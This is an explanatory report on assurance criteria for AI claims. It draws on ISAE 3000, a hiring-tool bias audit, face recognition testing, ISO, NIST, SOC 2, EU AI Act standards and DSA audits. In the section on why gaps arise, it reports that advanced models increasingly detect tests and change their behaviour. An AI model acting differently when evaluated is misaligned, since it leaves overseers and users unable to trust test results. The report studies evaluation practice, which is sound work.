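# Criteria for Judging Technical Claims About AI Systems: Gaps in Existing Standards and How to Fill Them

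## What an assurance criterion is and how an assessor uses it

Assurance is a service in which an independent assessor examines a claim and issues a conclusion that other people can rely on. Its best-known form is the audit of a company's accounts. Companies now also make claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as that a system is accurate, fair, safe or robust. These are technical claims, meaning they concern how the system behaves rather than how its maker is run. To confirm or reject a technical claim, an assessor needs a criterion, which is a benchmark that specifies the property, the measure, the procedure and the required result.

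Suppose an assessor must check the claim "the hiring system is fair". Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 60 men and 40 women are qualified, and the system selects exactly those 100 people. An assessor who takes fairness to mean equal selection rates finds that women are selected at two-thirds the rate of men. Another, who takes it to mean that qualified people are selected regardless of sex, finds no errors. Both have calculated correctly. They disagree because the claim doesn't specify what "fair" means, and more evidence about the system would not settle that.

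Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI uses the same example in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Brown writes that nobody can audit "the system is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates are balanced across demographic groups, within a defined tolerance, against a named standard. *AI assessments*, a policy paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the audit firm EY, similarly warns that words such as "fairness" and "transparency" are ambiguous until someone specifies them, and that vague criteria can make it difficult to give assurance at all.

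An assessor could judge this version: "Among applicants whom version 3 of the system scored in 2025 on its default settings, the share of women scoring at or above the overall median was at least 0.8 times the share of men." The assessor can get the records, redo the calculation and answer yes or no. The 0.8 comes from US federal guidelines, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. People can still object that 0.8 is too low or that selection rates are the wrong thing to compare, but both choices are now visible. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard. It defines audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy, and it requires that they let the auditor form an "unambiguous opinion"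 from evidence the auditor can obtain.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for this kind of work. Its standard that fits AI is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Nothing more specific to AI seems to be on the way. In March 2026, IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) added some information gathering on other subjects of assurance, but the only example it names is digital tagging of company reports. The plan's seven current projects include neither a standard for AI claims nor a revision of ISAE 3000.

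The standard distinguishes five roles, which are easiest to see in a real case. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers AI Interviewer, a product of the hiring-software company Eightfold AI. A large language model writes questions from a job description and a candidate's résumé, and the candidate answers them aloud. Another model scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each item of a rubric, and the hiring manager sees the average. Eightfold wanted an audit that would satisfy New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about that audit is public.

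| Role in ISAE 3000 | What the party does | In the Eightfold audit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | Eightfold, which offers the interviewer |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the results | Eightfold, which ran the bias tests in May 2026 |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms with the assessor | Presumably Eightfold, to which BABL AI addressed its opinion |
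| Practitioner (here, the assessor) | Gathers evidence and issues the conclusion | BABL AI |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the basis of the results | Presumably New York employers that use the tool, and their applicants |

Eightfold fills three of the five roles, which IAASB permits and describes as common. However, the assessor cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user. Other arrangements are possible for AI. Brown imagines a developer as the responsible party, a specialist technical firm as the measurer, and a regulator or corporate customer that both commissions the work and relies on it.

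The way AI Interviewer scores candidates from different groups is what IAASB calls the "underlying subject matter". Applying the criteria to it produces the "subject matter information", which in this case is a set of tables. They show that 75.4% of 1,250 men and 74.7% of 395 women scored at or above the median, a ratio of 0.990 between the two rates. The tables cover the interviewer only when used with default questions and rubrics and the job descriptions most common among Eightfold's clients, so the figures may not apply if an employer rewrites the rubric.

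Small differences in the wording of a criterion can change such figures. The city's rule, as BABL AI quotes it, counts candidates who score above the sample's median, but Eightfold counted those at or above it. In Eightfold's table for race and ethnicity, every group has a rate between 0.65 and 0.68, although no more than half of a sample can score above its own median. If the median comes from that same sample, many candidates must have scored exactly the median, and the two wordings would give different rates.

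Before looking at any evidence, an assessor working under ISAE 3000 must determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether the intended users will have access to them. If not, the assessor raises this with the engaging party, and if nothing changes, must refuse the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Even then, the report must not cite the standard. An assessor who discovers the problem after starting work must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to conclude. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject matter, the assessor can take on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. This option suits AI claims rather well. A general claim of fairness would fail at this stage, but a comparison of men's and women's scoring rates could go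 ahead.

The assessor then gathers evidence and looks for misstatements. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported information and what the criteria, properly applied, would have produced. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the information. Under this definition, a figure that correctly reports a badly chosen measure contains no misstatement, so the assessor can catch the bad choice only earlier, when deciding whether the criteria are suitable.

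### What makes a criterion suitable

IAASB does not accept "vague descriptions of expectations" or judgments of an individual's experiences as criteria. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. The updated text of IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) keeps the 2013 definitions of these characteristics.

- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that "assists decision-making by the intended users". A high score on general medical exam questions does little to help a hospital decide whether a model can read its own chest X-rays.
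- Completeness: the resulting information does not "omit relevant factors that could reasonably be expected to affect decisions". A criterion for face recognition at a border that counts false matches and ignores missed ones is incomplete.
- Reliability: different assessors, in similar circumstances, get "reasonably consistent measurement or evaluation". If each of them decides alone which chatbot answers are "harmful", they will report different rates for the same chatbot.
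- Neutrality: the information is "free from bias as appropriate in the engagement circumstances". A developer that tries ten test sets and writes the one with the best result into the criterion has tilted it.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the information. A personnel manager can follow "women passed at 0.8 times the rate of men", but probably not an unexplained difference in log-loss between groups.

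Assessors use professional judgment to decide how much weight to give each characteristic in a given engagement, and criteria that suit one purpose may not suit another. In an example from IAASB, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Assessors could apply either measure consistently, yet the two could give opposite results, so reliability alone is not enough to recommend a criterion.

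### Established and specifically developed criteria

Criteria can come from laws, recognised expert bodies, industry groups, journals, commercial vendors, or the parties to a single engagement. The source affects how much work the assessor has to do. ISAE 3000 presumes that established criteria are suitable. These are criteria that law or regulation prescribes, or that an authorised or recognised body of experts has issued after a transparent due process. For criteria from expert bodies, the presumption applies only if they are relevant to what the intended users need to know. The assessor still has to determine whether established criteria are suitable, but needs a reason to depart from the presumption.

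An assessor cannot presume that criteria developed for one engagement are suitable. FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria*, guidance for Canadian practitioners, likewise says that an assessor cannot presume suitability where criteria are neither established nor prescribed by law. The assessor has to establish that the criteria meet each characteristic of suitability. Specifically developed criteria are unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its intended users. IAASB considers it desirable that those users, or the engaging party, acknowledge that the criteria fit their purpose. Without that acknowledgement, the assessor may need to do more work. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the report must also tell readers so. The assessor remains responsible for establishing suitability even if the client drafted the criteria.

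New York's rule prescribes part of the measure used in the Eightfold audit. A bias audit must calculate a selection rate for each race, ethnicity and sex category that employers have to report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. BABL AI added a much longer set of criteria, constructed specifically for the law's requirements, on the dataset, the calculations, internal governance and risk assessment. It explained that generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms do not currently exist. If a ratio is below 0.8, one of these criteria requires the company to justify the result by reference to its possible sources, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 and an acceptable justification could pass. Readers can work this out because BABL AI printed the criteria in its report, which is a good argument for the rule that intended users must have access to the criteria.

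Brown thinks most criteria in AI auditing today are specifically developed, which puts a heavier burden on the auditor. Brown's firm sells AI audits and so has an interest in how people in the field see them, but this claim does little to promote them.

### Levels of assurance and types of engagement

An assessor can offer reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of an inappropriate conclusion to "an acceptably low level" and then states an opinion directly. BABL AI gave this kind of opinion when it concluded that Eightfold's bias testing and results accord with the criteria "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A limited assurance conclusion about Eightfold's interviewer would read roughly,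 "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the results are materially misstated." IAASB attaches no percentage to either level. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, since assessors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, the lower level, so a company cannot make a vague claim assessable by asking for limited assurance. An assessor who lacks enough evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

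Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the assessor applies the criteria, and the assessor concludes whether the results are free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the assessor applies the criteria and reports the outcome. The Eightfold audit follows the attestation pattern because Eightfold did the testing. If BABL AI had run the tests, the engagement would have been direct, even if Eightfold had signed a statement accepting responsibility for the figures. The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements, but assessors may adapt them for direct engagements.

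Lam and colleagues describe nearly the same choice for algorithm audits, between "direct assessment" and "indirect verification". They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own procedures on verification, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who have run the tests may be too involved to judge them. The second reason has some merit, but verification leaves the assessor heavily dependent on the company's records. BABL AI, for example, says in its entry on the UK government's website that its audits require only detailed documentation that the auditors can verify, with no integration into a company's technical workflow.

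### Testing a system and giving assurance on the results

Testing produces a measurement of the system. Assurance, in the sense of ISAE 3000, is an independent conclusion about whether that measurement should be believed. Brown describes assurance as a separate layer above testing, in which a professional judges the evidence from the tests. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the word more broadly to cover measuring, evaluating and communicating, which includes a company's own tests. But it is stricter about criteria, stating that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

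In the Eightfold case, the testing consisted of calculating scoring rates. For sex, Eightfold used records of real candidates who had reported their own gender. It had too few records for race and ethnicity, so it had a language model play candidates in simulated interviews. The model worked from 12 personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and only each candidate's name signalled their group. BABL AI's auditors instead inspected documents and samples of the test data, interviewed staff and observed some of the analysis.

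BABL AI drew special attention to the simulated data and cautioned that real interviews might turn out differently, but it did not modify its opinion. This is consistent with its criteria, which require a company to describe its dataset and justify it as representative, and BABL AI accepted the justification. But a test that varies only the name could not detect, for instance, whether the software transcribes some accents worse than others. The results on sex also leave out 1,235 applicants of unknown gender, about 43% of the 2,880 people in the historical data. An employer who reads only the word "pass" learns none of this, and BABL AI expressly excluded certifying the model as "bias-free" from the scope of its audit.

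A client can also hire an accountant to carry out agreed-upon procedures, such as recalculating the ratios in a table. The accountant reports the factual findings and gives no conclusion. The report is useful to a reader who can interpret the findings without help, but the IAASB does not count this kind of work as assurance.

### Conformity assessment

Like accountants, engineers and product regulators have a system for judging claims. Theirs is called conformity assessment; it covers testing, inspection, verification and certification, and is governed by the ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards. The UK government describes it as a process that demonstrates whether a product or system meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market, often with performance testing. According to ACCA and EY, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drawing on conformity assessment, particularly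 an ISO standard for product certification schemes, for a framework to support compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

Certifiers call "requirements" what accountants call "criteria", but neither could assess a hiring system against a requirement that it be "fair". Some certificates cover a company's processes rather than its product. A certificate issued under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, would not show an employer whether the hiring system scores women and men alike.

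## Checking what existing standards already settle

An assessor judging a claim should first look for a published standard that covers it, since established criteria would save the work of writing new ones. But a standard's title is a poor guide to whether it contains any criteria. Some of the best-known standards with "AI" in their names contain none for judging what an AI system does.

### Five questions to ask of a standard

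Suppose an insurer claims that its chatbot "answers customers' questions about their policies accurately". An assessor can check any standard against this claim by asking five questions.

1. Does the standard address the system, or only the organisation behind it? A quick check is to find the sentences with "shall", the word ISO uses for requirements, and look at their subjects. "The organisation shall document its tests" is about the insurer. "The error rate shall not exceed 2%" is about the chatbot.
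2. Does it specify the property? "Performance" could mean that answers are correct, complete or fast.
3. Does it fix a measure and a test procedure? Two assessors who follow the text separately should get about the same number.
4. Does it set a threshold, or a way to derive one? A formula that ties the permitted error rate to the cost of a wrong answer would count, but "an appropriate level" would not.
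5. Does it specify how much evidence is enough? Ten correct answers out of ten and 1,000 out of 1,000 are both 100%, but the larger test supports a much stronger conclusion.

Standards often leave a question for the company to decide, with wording such as "in accordance with specifications" or "as determined by the organisation". The assessor then has to look for the answer in the company's own documents. Any criterion found there is a specifically developed criterion, even though an international standard referred the assessor to it.

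A document's type also affects what it settles. An ISO technical report contains information but no requirements, so a system cannot conform to one. A draft has not completed its due process, so its criteria are not yet established.

Partial answers are still useful. If a standard specifies the property, the measure and the test but no threshold, the assessor could confirm that "the chatbot answered 93% of the test questions correctly" but would still have no basis for the word "accurately".

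### Face recognition, where most of the answers exist

Face recognition does better on these questions than most other uses of AI. A system at a passport gate compares two photographs, calculates a similarity score, and treats them as the same person if the score is high enough. It can wrongly accept two different people as one (a false match) or reject a genuine traveller (a false non-match). ISO/IEC 19795-1, published in 2006 and revised in 2021, defines how to measure such errors and how to plan, run and report a test.

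The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such tests on a large scale. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against visa photos, police mugshots and other images that the developers have never seen. It reports each product's false non-match rate at a fixed false match rate, because otherwise a developer could improve one figure by letting the other get worse. In 2019 NIST compared demographic groups across 189 algorithms and found that many had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. Such tests can therefore measure fairness in at least one sense, which is how much error rates differ between groups.

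ISO/IEC 19795-1 also gives rules of thumb for test size. If a system makes no false matches in N independent comparisons, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. A tester who wants to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs at least 3,000 comparisons with no false matches.

Neither the standard nor NIST's tests set a pass mark. Whoever relies on the system has to choose one, and the shared measure makes that fairly easy. For example, NIST's separate 2017 digital identity guidelines required a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or better for biometric logins to federal services.

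Most of the circumstances that made all this possible had little to do with the skill of standards committees. The question of whether two photographs show the same person has a true answer, which passport and police records usually contain. Governments wanted to buy the technology and owned millions of suitable photographs. They also had a public laboratory with no product of its own to sell, which could require every developer to submit software in the same format. The work also took a long time. The US government began its programme of comparative face recognition tests in 1993, thirteen years before the ISO standard appeared.

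ISO/IEC 19795 distinguishes tests on stored images from tests with live volunteers and tests in actual use. A good result on visa photos comes from stored images, so it does not establish that a camera in a dim shop will recognise people, which would need evidence from tests with live people.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and audit itself. One control in its annex comes close to covering the insurer's claim. It requires the organisation to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. But the insurer chooses the criteria, so two insurers could both hold valid certificates even if one required 99% correct answers and the other 70%.

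The certificate has some value to an assessor, because a certified insurer should at least have a written test plan and records of following it. But it doesn't show whether the plan was adequate for testing this claim.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including how competent their auditors must be and how to determine the time an audit needs. These requirements should make certificates from different bodies more comparable, but they don't cover what an AI system produces.

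### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it lists properties that a trustworthy AI system should have, including validity and reliability, safety, security, and fairness. Its "Measure" function includes evaluating performance under conditions similar to deployment and documenting the results. NIST says the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which depends on context, and it does not set limits for any property. It does not specify how to measure the properties either, so one insurer could count customers' thumbs-up clicks, another could have claims handlers check 2,000 answers, and both could report that they had followed the framework.

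*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a line-by-line review of NIST's framework, a British data protection toolkit and a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers looked for passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, and four industry experts checked the results. The researchers logged 136 concerns across the three documents, in categories that included "under-defined process" (missing instructions) and "ambiguous specification" (text that readers could interpret differently). They concluded that NIST's framework leaves about 69% of the risks they identified unaddressed.

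That percentage depends on the researchers' own list of risks and on treating a general framework as a security standard. Their agreement on where the problems lay is more informative. They worked separately on the NIST text and reached a reliability score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The vague passages seem easy to find, even if people would clarify them differently.

### SOC 2 and its 2026 drafts

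A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes the criteria, known as the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes how corporate buyers made these reports close to compulsory by demanding them from suppliers. Many companies that sell AI products will therefore have one.

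Processing integrity is the category closest to the chatbot claim, since it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The audit firm Schellman considers it very relevant to AI, but says it is one of the rarest categories in SOC 2 examinations and generally applies only to businesses such as payroll providers and claims processors. The criteria define accuracy relative to the company's own specifications. This works well for payroll, where the right amount follows from the salary and the tax tables, but a company with a chatbot would first have to specify what a correct answer is.

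Advice from another audit firm, Baker Tilly, shows the risk of checking controls instead of a model's behaviour. Under the heading "Bias and fairness", it suggests access controls, logging and monitoring of model behaviour, version records and infrastructure security. These are sensible, but a company could have all of them and never find out whether its model rejects more women than men, unless it chose to monitor that.

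In October 2026 the AICPA released a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria that covers AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the new topics as AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and the risks of automated decisions. None of these is a limit on how often a model may be wrong. Model monitoring comes closest to AI behaviour, but a company can monitor a model diligently while its performance declines.

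The AICPA proposes these topics as "points of focus", which are considerations attached to a criterion and carry less weight than the criterion itself. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing guide, a company's controls need not address every point of focus, and the company and its auditor determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027.

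A separate AICPA draft from November concerns how a company describes its information system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* includes the system description among its AI-related considerations. A fuller description could help a customer understand what the chatbot is for and which data it draws on, but not how often it gives a wrong answer. The AICPA may not expect SOC 2 to be enough on its own, since it has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

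### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does set requirements for behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and their providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The insurer's chatbot would probably fall outside this group. The Act does not define "appropriate", but the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

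The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, so it mostly concerned the organisation. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the standards process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to assessors because an expert body's criteria count as established only if its process was transparent.

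EU lawmakers have postponed the obligations that the standards are meant to support. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moves a second group of high-risk deadlines to August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

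The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo's main complaint is overregulation, but the criticism also applies to criteria, since a later deadline does not define an appropriate level of accuracy. The standards might define one for some uses. The Commission's request covers metrics for particular kinds of system where these are justified, but it is hard to predict how many metrics the committees will agree on.

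### ISO/IEC technical standards on AI

ISO and IEC also publish documents about AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) defines a quality model with characteristics such as functional correctness and robustness. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes measures of bias, including equal selection rates and equal treatment of qualified people, the two meanings of fairness that divided the assessors of the hiring system. It is a technical report (TR), so it doesn't require the use of either measure.

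ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A tester can sometimes use these methods to prove that no change to an input within a given range will alter the output. The tester still has to decide how wide the range should be, and a network that withstands tiny changes to an image may fail on larger ones.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), which covers systems that sort things into classes, probably comes closest to a test procedure. It defines measures such as precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of relevant cases that the system caught), and includes statistical tests for comparing classifiers. An assessor could use it on software that sorts insurance claims into "pay" and "investigate". It is less useful for the chatbot, which writes free text, because someone first has to grade each answer as right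 or wrong. Graders may disagree about an answer that is correct but omits a policy exclusion.

Newer work includes the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the series as extending the technical basis for tests across a system's life. None of these documents contains a general pass mark.

Here are the answers for each standard, with face recognition in the last row for comparison.

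| Standard | System or organisation? | Property | Measure and test | Threshold | Enough evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | For the management system only | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification bodies | No | No | No | For certification audits only | Published 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Both | Yes, in broad terms | No | No, deliberately | No | Version 1.0, voluntary |
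| SOC 2 criteria | Mainly the organisation's controls | Partly, under processing integrity | No | Company's specifications | For controls only | Revision out for comment |
| European harmonised standards | Both | Yes | Possibly for some uses | Act requires an "appropriate level" | Not yet settled | In development, behind schedule |
| ISO/IEC technical standards | System | Yes | Good for classifiers, weaker for free text | No | In part | Several published, more in progress |
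| ISO/IEC 19795 and NIST face recognition tests | System | Yes | Yes | Users set it on a shared scale | Yes, rules on test size | In use |

### Two other accounts of what is missing

In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues also compared ten instruments, chosen to represent different types, from international guidance to company toolkits. Using public documents, they rated each instrument as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. They mention eight dimensions in the text, but the published table has seven. Four of them bear most directly on technical claims.

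| Instrument | Measurement | Assurance | Impact | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | Strong | None | None |
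| HELM Safety benchmark | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Corporate toolkits | Strong | None | Partial | None |

The measurement ratings are higher than the answers to the five questions would suggest. Seven of the ten instruments are rated "strong", including NIST's framework, which does not specify any measure. "Strong" must therefore not require a procedure that would lead two assessors to the same number. The ratings still show a difference within ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, which are strong on assurance but only partial on measurement, so independent checking is further along there than agreement about what to measure. Only IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme, and the Digital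 Trust Label, a Swiss scheme for consumers, are strong on both.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues emphasise a different gap. They found that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves, and that almost none gives buyers a signal they can use. They propose independent certification of real-world outcomes. This is reasonable, since a chatbot could answer every question correctly and customers could still have to phone for help. But certification would need more criteria, and "benefit" is at least as hard to define as "accurate".

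Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, blame missing evidence. In their account, an organisation is justified in taking a decision D, such as deploying a system, only if its confidence given the evidence E exceeds a threshold for that decision:

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and monitors whether its errors change. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. They conclude that only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy the model.

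This is a good argument for asking how much evidence is enough. They also find that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework give little explicit treatment to whether people who claim 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, or whether old results still apply. But two assessors with all of Hospital A's evidence could still disagree about whether 94% is accurate enough for a diagnosis. Srivastava and Sah require organisations to set the threshold τ in advance but do not prescribe its value. They also score confidence in decisions rather than in claims, partly to avoid claims "whose definitions are themselves contested", but an assessor who has to confirm or reject a claim can't avoid them.

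Their framework is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested it against the results of real decisions. Still, the two problems seem to need solving together. If a regulator set the minimum at 90%, Hospital B would appear to meet it with a figure that nobody had checked.

### Why the gaps arise

Part of the reason is that committees write many of these standards for every sector at once. ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit a hospital, a bank and a video game company. No single error rate applies to all their systems, so requiring each organization to define its own criteria may be the most specific rule a committee could agree on.

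Even when everyone accepts a measure, the right threshold depends on the use. Suppose a face recognition system has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. At a login screen, where the system compares a stranger with one account holder, the stranger has a 0.1% chance of getting in. At a railway station, a camera that compares each passenger with 10,000 photographs on a watchlist would produce about ten false matches per passenger. A single limit for "face recognition" would be too loose for the station or needlessly strict for the login. A standard should still offer a way to derive the threshold, for instance from the number of comparisons and the harm each error causes, but general AI standards rarely include one.

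Reaching consensus is also slow. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). At six years, standards requested in 2023 would arrive in 2029, after the AI Act takes full effect. The proposal includes clearer deadlines and clarifies the use of "common specifications", a back-up for when standards are not ready. These changes might produce documents sooner, but a deadline can also push a committee towards wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

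Nobody yet knows how to measure some properties well. Face recognition results can be checked against recorded correct answers, but no such record exists for whether a chatbot is "helpful" or "safe". The systems that most need testing are also harder to test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so test results may not show how a model behaves in use. If a committee fixed a test procedure today, the next generation of models might be able to detect it.

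Finally, committees and companies have reasons to avoid numerical limits even where they could set them. Companies whose products might fail a limit often have experts on the committee. Customers and courts can also hold a company to any limit it adopts. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give a more principled reason, warning that companies may treat a minimum as the goal and stop improving once they reach it. New York's rule on hiring tools avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their selection ratios without setting a minimum, but this leaves readers to decide what counts as fair.

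Defenders of process standards can fairly reply that these standards were not written to certify behaviour. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree, writing that most of the instruments they reviewed do their intended job competently. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* likewise attributes the problem to a mismatch between what the frameworks cover and what organisations rely on them for. Unlike a test result, a process standard can also require a company to keep checking a system that changes every few months. These points defend the standards, but they do not justify an insurer answering a question about its chatbot's accuracy with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

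## What auditors did when criteria were missing

The European Union and New York City both required audits of algorithmic systems before anyone had settled how the systems should behave. Auditors still had to report on time, and their reports show how they reached conclusions, or sometimes avoided reaching them, without recognised criteria.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, such as YouTube, TikTok and X. These services must explain their recommender systems (the software that decides what each user sees), act on reports of illegal content, protect minors, and assess the risks they create for society. Each must also pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies.

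These duties now apply to chatbots too. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, so ChatGPT's first audit report should be ready by about the end of 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) requires auditors to work to reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels in ISAE 3000. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

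The regulation gives much less detail about what counts as compliance. It tells auditors to define their criteria using information from the company, including the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself. For example, if a platform must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and has decided that this means within 72 hours, the auditor starts from 72 hours. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has doubts about the benchmark, the regulation's preamble says the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

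Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that auditors may use a company's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because the DSA requires them to assess compliance with the law itself. This seems right, but the regulation's wording makes a less demanding reading easy to defend.

The rules on testing leave auditors a similar choice. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and analyse whether the company complies. They have to test the algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. The preamble suggests demanding methods, such as reproducing a company's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment and deliberately attacking it, but doesn't specify what result any of these tests should produce.

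### One duty, three different tests

Article 27(3) of the DSA requires platforms that offer several recommender options, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one, to let users choose and change their preferred option at any time, through a control that is easy to reach. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked this and two other duties in four reports from the first round, published in 2024. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the Article 27(3) duty a year later.

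| Platform | Auditor and year | What the auditor checked | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY, 2024 | Whether recommendations changed when a user changed the options | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY, 2024 | Whether the control existed and was easy to reach | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG, 2024 | Whether the options altered the recommender appropriately throughout the audit period | Negative, for lack of evidence |
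| X | BDO, 2025 | Whether the control existed and was easy to reach | Positive |

TikTok failed the most demanding test of the three. YouTube might have failed it too, but EY reported only a comparison of YouTube's outputs before and after a settings change. EY also used different tests for different clients. None of the auditors stated how much the recommendations had to change, so a control with a barely noticeable effect could have passed.

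The negative conclusion for TikTok is also odd. Under the Commission's rules, "negative" means the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform did not comply. An auditor who lacks evidence should decline to reach a conclusion.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, reached a similar view from its own comparison of the first recommender audits. It found that, without clear standards, the audits' effectiveness depended on which firm did them and how that firm defined key terms.

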